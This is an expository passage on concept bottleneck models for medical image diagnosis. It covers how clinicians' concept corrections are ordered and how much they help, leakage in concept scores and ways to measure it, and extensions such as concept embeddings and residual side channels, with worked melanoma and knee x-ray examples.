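Clinicians are unlikely to check every concept on every image, so the order in which they check them matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing that order. The simplest is to start with the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. Another is to start with the concept whose answer is expected to change the label prediction most. For each concept, the program runs the head with the concept set to absent and then to present, measures how far each result is from the current prediction, and averages the two distances, weighted by how likely each answer is. The distance measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

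The two rules select different concepts in the melanoma example:

| Concept | Predicted value | Melanoma probability if absent | Melanoma probability if present | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.032 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.066 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.025 |

The uncertainty rule starts with the streaks, because 0.7 is closest to 0.5. The expected-change rule starts with the veil because, although a veil has a low predicted probability, finding one would change the result a great deal.

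On the birds, choosing concepts at random took 43 corrections to halve the error, while starting with the most uncertain took 12. The expected-change rule did best on SkinCon, a set of skin disease images annotated by medical experts, but its lead over random choice was smaller. The rule needs 2k + 2 runs of the head for k concepts, which takes little time compared with an expert's work. Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a budget of corrections across a batch of images works better than giving every image the same number. A hospital could apply this by spending most of its experts' time on the difficult scans.

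Chauhan and colleagues combined uncertainty and effect on the label with the cost of asking, in a method called CooP (cooperative prediction):

score = α × uncertainty + β × effect on the label − γ × cost

CooP requests the concept with the highest score, inserts the answer, recomputes the scores and repeats until the budget runs out. Chauhan and colleagues tuned the three weights on validation data. Their formula for the effect averages the possible new label probabilities and compares that average with the old probability, so a possible rise and fall can cancel out. In the melanoma example, the veil could move the probability to 0.38 or 0.82, but the average is about 0.47, almost the same as before. The uncertainty term may partly compensate for this.

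For chest x-rays, the researchers consulted domain experts and then set the costs: 1 for very easy findings, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. A non-expert can often recognise a fracture or a support device, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings need a radiologist. CooP outperformed any fixed order of questions on the chest x-rays and the knees, and taking costs into account improved the result for the same total cost. The size of the gain is unclear, because it is 5–10% after five questions in the paper's summary but 20–25% in its results section. On the knees, a reinforcement-learning method did slightly better than CooP after the first few questions.

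The chest task also makes corrections look more useful than they are. Its label is whether the x-ray is normal, and its 13 concepts are mostly abnormalities. A doctor who has confirmed a fracture already knows that the x-ray is not normal and has little need for the model's prediction. No people took part in this experiment either.

### Corrections that do not help

Correcting every concept reduced the error on bird images to zero but left about 29% of SkinCon predictions wrong. Under sequential and joint training, corrections on SkinCon increased the error, no matter which rule selected the concepts. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept list was too limited and that the heads had relied on extra information in the uncorrected scores. Their experiments with artificial data support the first explanation. Correcting all available concepts removed every error when the list was complete,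 but left an error of about 13% when half of the relevant concepts were missing.

The perfect result on the birds is partly due to the labels. Like Koh and colleagues, Shin and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so a full set of corrections nearly identifies the species. For an unusual bird, the "correct" value can contradict the photograph. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, so a black tern with white underparts gets the right label only if someone enters "black".

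Another common practice is to enter "absent" when a concept is not visible. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs where the model had predicted every concept correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. A radiologist would be doing the same by entering "no spur" when the angle of the x-ray hides the edge of the bone. Leaving the model's estimate in place would be safer. Chauhan and colleagues made a related simplification when they prepared the chest data, recording findings labelled "uncertain" as absent.

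### Letting one answer update related concepts

In a standard CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even when the correction is evidence about them. Ruling out irregular streaks may also make an atypical pigment network less likely, but a dermatologist would have to correct that concept separately.

The stochastic concept bottleneck model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues learns how concepts vary together. For each image, its network predicts a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean μᵢ for each concept and a covariance matrix Σ. The entry Σᵢⱼ is positive when the logits of concepts i and j tend to rise together. If a user's answer moves the logit of concept i from μᵢ to ηᵢ′, the mean for concept j becomes:

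μⱼ′ = μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ)(ηᵢ′ − μᵢ)

In the melanoma example, the logits are about 0.8 for streaks and about 2.2 for an atypical pigment network. Suppose each logit has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. If ruling out streaks lowers the streaks logit by 2, the network logit falls by 1, to 1.2. At these mean logits, the probability of an atypical network drops from 0.90 to 0.77.

The size of the initial move now matters more, because it affects every related concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues replace the fixed percentiles with a value chosen for each image. They pick the value that makes the user's answer most likely, provided it moves the prediction toward that answer and stays within a 99% confidence region around the model's original prediction. The head receives yes-or-no values, with the user's answers inserted directly.

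The model was about as accurate as its competitors before any correction, but a few corrections made it more accurate than them on birds, everyday photographs and artificial data. An earlier method that predicts concepts one after another matched or beat it when users corrected nearly all the concepts, but took about 15 times as long to make predictions on the birds. Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not test medical images, and they leave the effect of users' mistaken corrections to future work. Such mistakes are riskier here than in a standard CBM because they also change the predictions for concepts that the user never checked.

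### Intervening on a black box

Koh and colleagues thought it was unclear how to change a single concept inside a black-box network. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this that requires concept labels only on a small validation set.

1. They train a probe q that predicts the concepts from the network's activations z at one layer.
2. When a user supplies concept values c′, they search for new activations z′ that stay close to z but make the probe output c′. The search minimises λ × L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′), where d is the distance between the two sets of activations. A larger λ puts more weight on matching the user's values.
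3. They pass z′ through the rest of the network and read off the new label.

To compare models, they define *intervenability* as the average label loss before an intervention minus the average loss after it. A positive value means that corrections help. The measure is differentiable, so they can also train models to increase it. In their main experiments, they keep the early layers and the probe fixed and retrain the later layers to predict the right label from the edited activations.

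They tested this on chest x-rays from hospitals in Boston and Stanford, again classifying images as normal or abnormal. Corrections did not usefully change the original black boxes' predictions, perhaps because those predictions did not depend much on the listed findings. After retraining, the black boxes improved more with corrections than a jointly trained CBM did. The retrained network was also more accurate before any correction, with an AUROC of 0.81 on the Boston images, compared with 0.79 for the original black box and 0.77 for the CBM.

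Users can correct concepts in the retrained network, but it does not explain the original one. Its later layers have learned to respond to the listed concepts, so a change in its output shows how the retrained network uses them. The untuned result is more informative about the original network, and discouraging for anyone hoping to explain an existing chest x-ray classifier with these concepts.

Entering false concept values can also test whether the predicted label depends on the concepts, since accuracy should fall if it does. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both true and false values and finds that models whose internal evidence matches their concepts more closely gain more accuracy from true values and lose more from false ones. It also considers another explanation, that a model may respond strongly because its bottleneck has more capacity and not because it bypasses the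 concepts less.

### When the corrections are fallible

The medical image experiments above assume that every correction matches the recorded label. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) varies this assumption using generated images of robots. Each robot belongs to one of two fictional types, determined by a known rule from physical features such as head shape. The black-box model is right 88% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a standard CBM that has all the concepts in the rule.

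| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With a perfect oracle, one well-chosen correction provides nearly all the benefit. With the simulated expert, one correction brings the CBM roughly level with the black box, and further corrections make it worse, presumably because they overwrite predictions that were already right.

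The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but its corrections were of little use. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, which it answered no better than chance. The CBM could not detect knees either, so that concept needed correcting most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers on that concept, the two correctors' results swapped too. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value, which depends on how accurate it is where the CBM fails.

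Even perfect corrections can't fully make up for concepts missing from the list. In another version, the list named only the six foot shapes that appeared in training, although the test robots had ten. After all corrections, the CBM was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others, and its overall accuracy was still about two percentage points below the black box's. Three more complex kinds of concept model, which also pass on information from outside the list, did not beat the black box either.

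Skirzyński and colleagues also found that a seemingly sensible constraint on the head's weights can make corrections less useful. They prevented the head from giving the knees concept a negative weight, which in practice set the weight to zero. Accuracy before corrections improved because the head no longer used an unreliable detector, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. A clinical team that constrains the signs of weights in this way should check accuracy both before and after corrections.

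Their second benchmark covers routine checking, where a model handles the easy cases and refers the rest to a person. The task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The CBM could decide about 80% of all grids without help while meeting a requirement of 99% accuracy on the grids it decided, compared with 3% for the black box. When the images were blurrier, each concept detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half, and the CBM decided only 59% on its own. Since one broken rule makes a grid invalid, this reduction in human work may not carry over to a diagnosis that adds up points from a checklist.

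The most relevant medical result comes from Derm7pt, a dataset of skin lesions that clinicians annotated with seven dermoscopic concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues corrected concepts only in lesions where a correction seemed likely to change the diagnosis. A CBM trained on the clinicians' annotations improved from 69.0% accuracy to 72.5% with up to one correction per lesion and 83.8% with up to five. A label-free CBM, which gets its concept values from a vision-language model, started at 69.7% and fell to 62.4% with up to one correction and 60.0% with up to two, even though every correction was accurate.

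On the robots, they traced a similar drop in accuracy to its source by rounding the models' own concept scores to yes or no and feeding them back in. The rounding changed no answers, but models with automatically generated concepts usually lost about as much accuracy as they did with true corrections. Those models had been using information in the exact scores that was not part of the concepts, and any intervention, correct or not, erased it.

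## Leakage: when concept scores carry more than the concept

*Leakage* occurs when concept scores carry information about the label that is not part of the concepts' meaning. Leakage can make a diagnosis more accurate, but the scores then no longer explain how the model reached it.

### How a score comes to carry the diagnosis

Suppose a skin model has only one concept, irregular streaks, and its training data contain two lesions with streaks, one a melanoma and the other harmless. If the concept predictor gives both a score of 0.9, the head receives the same input for each and can do no better than predict a melanoma probability of 0.5 for both.

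Now suppose the concept predictor gives the melanoma 0.9 and the harmless lesion 0.6. Both scores count as correct because both round to "present". But a head that computes the logit as 10 × (score − 0.75) gives the melanoma a probability of 0.82 and the harmless lesion 0.18. The diagnosis has improved because the score now carries information beyond whether streaks are present.

Joint training rewards this. Lowering the harmless lesion's score from 0.9 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the concept loss but reduces the label loss over the two lesions by 0.98, so the total loss falls when λ is 1. Raising λ does not solve the problem, because a much smaller gap can still separate the two lesions. Scores of 0.90 and 0.89 add only 0.01 to the concept loss, and a larger weight in the head can make up for the smaller gap.

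A dermatologist looking at the harmless lesion sees that the model has correctly detected streaks. If she confirms them by entering 1, the melanoma probability rises from 0.18 to 0.92, even though she has not corrected the model.

Information can also leak through the relation between two scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but the head can identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

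Not every gap in scores is leakage. The harmless lesion's streaks may be fainter, in which case 0.6 reflects real uncertainty about whether they are present. But a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects that uncertainty or information about the diagnosis.

Hard concepts remove the gap between the two lesions' scores by rounding both to 1, so the head has to treat them alike. But rounding also discards information about uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, while 0.49 becomes 0 even though it is close to 0.51.

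### Irrelevant concepts that still predict the label

Sequential training is not enough to prevent leakage, even though the concept predictor never sees the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false, and a head given the true concept values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. A head trained on the predicted probabilities reached 69%.

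The probabilities helped because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". They therefore contain some information about where the image lies among the others, as well as whether the concept is likely to be present. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone could be used to classify 86% of the digits correctly as odd or even.

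Mahinpei and colleagues then used concepts with no meaning. Each concept was a randomly weighted sum of pixel values and counted as present if the sum fell below a random threshold. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, this time with 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
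| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%. The hard concepts also did far better than guessing. This is hardly leakage in the strict sense, since the true concept values carry the information, but it means that high accuracy is poor evidence that a concept list is relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that even if a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors and the disease may not be associated in the data.

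Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were above zero. A network given the true signs of only two of them reached an AUROC of 0.875. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999, which was possible only by passing on information about the third. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas a score carrying only its own concept would have given 0.5. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not help reliably, because the unit often failed to learn it. Even when all three concepts were included, each score predicted the other two with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67.

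Concept whitening did not prevent leakage between concepts in their tests either. It removes correlation, but two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found extreme leakage in models that take their concepts from text. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, they replaced the concept list with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Both versions still classified everyday photographs from 100 categories with more than 85% accuracy.

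This happens because many of these models are linear in both steps. They compute the concept scores as W_c × z, where z is the list of numbers that a pretrained network produces for the image, and the label as W_f × W_c × z. The product of two matrices is also a matrix, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier with a concept list attached. The concepts place no restriction on the classifier only if there are at least as many of them as there are numbers in z. A list of seven dermoscopic criteria would restrict a linear model much more than a list of a thousand phrases does.

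Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step into the concept predictor so the two matrices no longer merge. They expect a real bottleneck to reduce accuracy, and try to recover some of it by training the head to imitate a linear classifier that uses all of z. They also propose checking the concept list before training. For each image, their method converts its matches with all the concepts into shares that add up to 1, then computes the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few concepts dominate.

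The non-linear step removes the algebraic shortcut but cannot fully prevent leakage, because the concept predictors of Mahinpei and colleagues were already non-linear and their scores still leaked. Training the head to imitate a classifier with access to everything may even make it rely on leaked information in the scores.

### One knee concept at a time

The clearest evidence from medical images comes from the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared each model with an oracle that predicted the grade from the recorded value of the same concept. A model that uses only its concept should do about as well as the oracle. The table gives the error in the grade (RMSE).

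| Model | One concept, lowest and highest error | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model performed almost as well with one concept as with all ten. Its lowest error, 0.44, came with a concept that was among the two least informative for the oracle, whose error with that concept was 0.80. The unit must have carried information about the grade beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues used the same λ as Koh and colleagues, so the weight on the concept loss was not unusually low, although training to predict the label does affect a single unit more strongly than it would each of ten.

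They describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the oracle. This is broadly right, but the sequential model did better than the oracle on some concepts (0.56 against 0.64 in one case), which fits the milder leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that delivers the intended benefits of a CBM. However, independent training was less accurate than joint training on the original knee and bird tasks.

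### A correct score read from the wrong place

A score can be free of leakage and still be misleading. Bone spurs and joint space narrowing tend to occur together, so a concept predictor could learn to predict a spur whenever the joint space is narrow. Its spur scores would be right for most knees but wrong for those with only one of the two findings, where a radiologist most needs them. The predictor could rely on an artefact or the image background in the same way.

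Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this fault by making heat maps of the pixels behind each concept score. All the maps they show are of birds. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in the independent model as well as the joint one, so a training scheme that limits leakage does not ensure that the model predicts a concept from the right region.

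The shared species labels may partly explain this, because a model can infer the leg colour from any part of the bird that identifies the species. Knee concepts are scored separately for each x-ray, so the bird maps are weak evidence about them. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing heat-map methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

Tests for leakage and tests for location answer different questions:

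| Test | Finds extra label information in a score | Finds a score read from the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a head trained on predicted scores with one trained on recorded values | yes | no |
| Replace the concepts with irrelevant ones | yes | no |
| Compute a leakage score | yes | no |
| Map the pixels that drive a concept score | no | yes, if the map is reliable |
| Hide the finding or change the background and see whether the concept score moves | no | yes |

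If a score matches the recorded value on every image, it carries no extra information, regardless of which part of the image the model used. But a map could highlight exactly the right streaks even when the score carries extra information, for example because the model scores harmless streaks lower.

In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) find where the model sees a concept, such as streaks, by altering the image instead of computing gradients. They train a StyleGAN, which generates images from a set of numbers, and an encoder that turns a real image into such numbers. The concept predictor takes these numbers as input.

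1. It shifts the numbers in the direction that raises or lowers the streaks score.
2. It generates the altered image and subtracts the unaltered reconstruction, which leaves a map of what changed.
3. It repeats this with shifts of different sizes, because a large shift also changes features that merely tend to accompany streaks.
4. It keeps the pixels that are among the most changed 5% in at least five of the maps.

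They tested the method on 3,611 skin images with seven melanoma concepts and 224,316 chest x-rays with 14 findings. They measured concept accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of detected concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that the model detects. The average F1 was 63% on the skin images, the same as for a model trained with human annotations of where each concept lies, and 39% on the chest x-rays, the same as for a standard CBM. Tying concepts to regions therefore did not visibly reduce concept accuracy. But at an F1 of 39%, even a precise map will often mark a finding that isn't there.

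Fang and colleagues use a fixed rule to derive the diagnosis from the concepts. Two or more predicted concepts mean melanoma, and any finding makes a chest x-ray abnormal. They don't report the rule's accuracy, so we don't know how much diagnostic accuracy their method loses. They also judge the maps by eye, using example images where theirs look sharper than those of other methods. The skin dataset includes annotations of where the concepts lie, so they could have measured how well the maps overlap with them.

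### Measuring leakage

The newer measures use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when the two are independent. For one concept, with true value C, predicted score Ĉ and label Y, the leakage is:

leakage = I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)

A high value means that the predicted score gives much more information about the diagnosis than the true presence or absence of the concept does. In the example of the two lesions, both have streaks, so knowing that streaks are present gives no information about the diagnosis, and I(C; Y) is 0. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 identify the melanoma with certainty, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no diagnosis with even odds, and the leakage is also 1 bit.

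A companion measure applies the same subtraction to pairs of concepts, to test whether the spur score reveals more about narrowing than real spurs do. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leakage about the label can be useful if a developer controls it, because it can make up for missing concepts, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

Skirzyński and colleagues computed both measures for four types of concept model with automatically discovered concepts, training each type once. A standard CBM scored 0.052 for leakage about the label. Two types that represent each concept by more than a single number scored about twice as much, 0.098 and 0.108. The energy-based CBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its predictions don't rely on extra information in the concept scores. A low leakage score is therefore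 reassuring only if the diagnosis depends on the concepts.

The subtraction can also hide leakage, because a poor concept predictor loses some of the information that the true concept carries about the label, and this loss can cancel out the leaked information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) avoids the problem by defining leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the predicted concepts give about the label once the true concepts are known. This quantity can't be negative. With either measure, the concept scores are continuous, so an analyst has to estimate the information from a limited sample, which gets harder as the number of concepts grows.

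A single number also does not show which patients leakage affects. Decision trees, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo proposed in 2024 for inspecting and controlling leakage, can help identify them. Suppose a tree sorts lesions by yes-or-no concepts until all lesions in a group have the same answers. If the exact concept scores still separate melanomas from harmless lesions within a group, that group may have leakage. Differences in how faint or bold the streaks are could produce the same pattern, so somebody still has to look at the images.

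### What hard concepts cost

Havasi and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose by using hard concepts, on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. For the records, the task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which alerts staff when vital signs suggest that a patient may deteriorate. The 22 concepts were findings such as "severe fever", and by construction they determine the score completely.

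In their hard model, the head learns from recorded yes-or-no values. For a new image, the model draws 200 possible lists of concepts according to the predicted probabilities, runs the head on each and averages the results. A streaks score of 0.6 would put streaks on about 120 of the 200 lists. The average therefore still reflects uncertainty about the concepts, but the head cannot learn a rule like the cut-off at 0.75 because it is not trained on the scores.

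| Model | Correct bird species | All bird concepts correct | Correct warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% |

With hard concepts, the model does 3.2 percentage points worse than the best soft model on the birds and 1.4 points worse on the warning scores. In the column for bird concepts, a photograph counts as correct only if all 112 attributes are right. The 0.1% for the first model therefore means that almost every photograph has at least one error, not that the model gets most attributes wrong.

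The last row shows Havasi and colleagues' remedy. An ordinary concept predictor predicts each concept separately, so it can give substantial probabilities to two concepts that exclude each other. A soft model's head can learn to correct for this, unlike a hard model's. Their *autoregressive* predictor predicts the concepts in order, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. This brought the hard model to within one point of the best soft model on the birds and slightly ahead of it on the warning scores. Training on the birds takes longer, at about four and a half hours instead of 53 minutes, calculated from their figures for time per pass and number of passes.

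On the bird data, the hard models had two-layer heads, while the soft models had linear ones. This advantage is unrelated to leakage and may account for part of the hard model's 6.7-point lead over the independent soft model, so hard concepts could reduce performance more than the table shows.

The ranking changed when Havasi and colleagues corrected the concept values. Soft models with sequential or joint training still made mistakes on both tasks after every concept had been set to its true value, while the hard models improved with each group of corrections. For a hospital that expects its doctors to correct the model, the hard models' loss of one to three points before correction may be acceptable.

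Another remedy keeps the scores soft. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues obtain them by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and uses the variation between runs to measure uncertainty. They report that these scores contain no leaked information.

### The case for tolerating leakage

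Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the field is wrong to treat leakage as always a fault. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a diagnosis depends on something missing from the list, a model without leakage cannot be accurate, and he doubts that many people would accept a large drop in accuracy for a purer explanation.

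His evidence comes from bird photographs with a list of only 22 attributes. An independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the species. A model with a deliberate side channel, 500 unlabelled units beside its concepts, identified 73.3%. Its concept scores were almost as good, with an average AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939 for the independent CBM.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and is separate from the part of the model that a user overwrites when correcting a concept. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises errors in the predicted label after every concept has been set to its true value. Corrections made the model with 500 extra units considerably more accurate when it was trained with this term, but did little without it.

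He also compared the five bottleneck units with the largest weights for each species. The leaky model with the extra term shared an average of 4.3 of these with the independent CBM, while a leaky model without the term shared only 2.0. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.5. On this measure, the leaky model with the extra term used the concepts in much the same way as a model most researchers would call interpretable.

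The argument is strongest when separate units carry the extra information, as they do here. In the example of the two lesions, the streaks score fails his second condition, because a dermatologist who confirms the streaks erases the leaked information about the diagnosis. In the model with separate units, a user can take each concept score at face value but still cannot see what the other 500 units contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

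He does not dispute that leakage can help a model exploit accidental patterns in its training data, but regards this as a problem of deep learning in general. The problem is hard to ignore in medical imaging, because if the unlabelled units respond to marks left by one hospital's scanner, the diagnosis may fail at another hospital even when every concept score is correct.

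## Models for concept sets that are incomplete

Leakage can improve a concept model's predictions most when its concept list omits something that matters for the diagnosis. A set of concepts is *complete* if the image adds no information about the label once the true concept values are known. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where X is the image, C the true concept values and Y the label.

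### Two patients with the same findings

Suppose two patients each have a lesion with an atypical pigment network and irregular streaks, but none of the other five signs on the seven-point checklist. Both lesions score 3 points, but only one is a melanoma. A strict bottleneck, whose head receives only yes-or-no concept values, must give both patients the same diagnosis and will be wrong about one. A better concept predictor or a larger head would not help, because the concept values are already correct and are the same for both patients.

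The same reasoning gives a ceiling for a whole dataset. For each list of concept values c, the best possible head picks the most common diagnosis y among the patients with that list:

highest accuracy = Σ_c P(c) × max_y P(y | c)

If 100 lesions have the same concept values and 70 of them are melanomas, a head that predicts the diagnosis from these values alone will misdiagnose at least 30. A team can estimate the maximum accuracy from its labels before training a model, but the estimate is far too optimistic when there are many concepts, because almost every patient then has a unique combination.

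A pair like this shows that the concept set is incomplete only if the photographs show a relevant difference that the checklist omits. In that case, the concepts are missing 1 bit of information about these two patients. If the lesions differ only in that one of them itches, no model could distinguish them using the photographs, and removing the bottleneck would not help.

The size of the gap varies. On the knee x-rays, the recorded values of all ten concepts predicted the grade with an error of only 0.16. On SkinCon, about 29% of predictions were still wrong after Shin and colleagues corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga expects most real lists to be incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need. He doubts that automatically generated lists solve the problem, since they require concepts that somebody can put into words and a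 pretrained model that recognises them in specialised images.

### A pair of vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace each concept's single number with a vector. For every concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent". A small scoring layer reads both and outputs the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The head then receives a mixture:

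ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

Suppose the blue-whitish veil has a probability of 0.2, a "present" vector of (3, 1) and an "absent" vector of (−1, 2). The head receives their weighted mixture, (−0.2, 1.8). If a dermatologist sees a veil and sets the probability to 1, the head receives (3, 1) instead.

The vectors differ from patient to patient. Another lesion might have a "present" vector of (1, 4) for the veil concept, so the head can give two patients different diagnoses even after a dermatologist has confirmed identical concept values for both. The model can therefore exceed the accuracy limit that an incomplete concept set would otherwise impose.

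To make corrections effective, the developers rehearse them during training with a procedure called RandInt. It replaces a concept's predicted probability with its true value 25% of the time. When that value is 1, the "absent" vector drops out of the mixture, so an error in the predicted label changes only the "present" vector.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared their embedding model with a hybrid CBM, whose bottleneck was equally wide but filled the additional space with units not tied to any concept. Both matched or beat a black box in accuracy. On an artificial task whose concepts reveal little about the label, both beat ordinary CBMs by up to 45 percentage points. When a program corrected the concepts on photographs of birds and faces, the embedding model's accuracy improved substantially, while the hybrid's hardly changed.

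The embedding model also withstood a few wrong corrections better than ordinary CBMs did. Its developers suggest that the vector for the wrong state still contains useful information about the label. This helps when a clinician marks a concept incorrectly, but it also means that marking a veil as absent does not remove everything the veil's vector contributes to the diagnosis.

They conclude that their model no longer has to trade accuracy against interpretability, which goes further than their evidence. In one test, they trained on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, then used a linear model to predict the other 84 from the learned vectors. The predictions were right 94.3% of the time, against 91.8% for the hybrid. They count this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable, but it could equally be a sign of leakage between concepts. All birds of a species share the same attribute labels, so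 vectors that identify the species would be enough to predict the other 84 attributes. The vectors for "white wings" did place birds of the same type close together.

A linear head also becomes harder to interpret. In the checklist, a veil adds 2 points for every patient, but here its contribution depends on the coordinates of each patient's vector, which have no names.

### A second path from image to label

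A side channel, also called a residual, leaves the concept scores as single numbers and adds a term that the network computes directly from the image:

logit = f(ĉ) + r(x)

The hybrid version of the post-hoc CBM, a bottleneck fitted to an already trained network, has this additive form. So does a linear head that takes unnamed units as inputs alongside the concepts, because it sums the contributions of both.

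Suppose a side channel contributes −2.5 in the earlier melanoma example, where a dermatologist corrects the veil from 0.2 to 1:

| | Concept term | Side-channel term | Logit | Melanoma probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | −0.1 | −2.5 | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| Veil corrected to present | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The correction still adds 1.6, but the answer stays "harmless". Without the side channel, the same correction changed it to "melanoma".

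This may be the right result, if the side channel contains real evidence that the lesion is harmless. But the network may have missed the veil in the side channel too, and overwriting the concept value does not correct that error. The dermatologist cannot tell from the number −2.5 which has happened. Training can weaken corrections further, because the concepts add little to the prediction when a side channel already predicts the label. If the weight on the veil shrank from 2 to 0.2, the same correction would add only 0.16.

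In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose updating the side channel whenever a user corrects a concept. They extend the stochastic CBM, which learns how concept logits vary together, to include unnamed residual units, 20 by default. Suppose one such unit has a mean of −1 and a covariance of 0.4 with the veil's logit, which has a variance of 1. If a user confirms the veil and its logit moves from −1.4 to 2.5, the unit's mean rises by 0.4 × 3.9 = 1.56, to 0.56.

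The update works only if a unit is moderately correlated with the concepts. A unit that is independent of them will not change when a concept is corrected, and one that correlates too strongly with them adds no information. Marcou and colleagues also add a training penalty, modelled on Espinosa Zarlenga's, for errors that remain after every concept has been corrected. They cut the concept lists in two standard datasets from 112 bird attributes to 22 and from 85 animal attributes to 9. They report better accuracy than competing models and that corrections still worked. They did not test the method on medical images, where the correlations between findings may change from one hospital to the next.

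### Adding to the expert list

Other models look for the missing concepts. Incremental residual CBMs, for example, first learn unnamed directions that improve the prediction and then try to match them to concepts that people can name. For medical images, *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines the experts' concepts with discovered ones. Wang, Hou and Chen (2024) describe the design in an earlier preprint of the same title.

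1. An image encoder, a convolutional network, turns the scan into a list of features.
2. Each concept has its own *adapter*, a single linear layer that turns the shared features into a vector for that concept, called its query. The idea is to stop the easily visible concepts from dominating the features.
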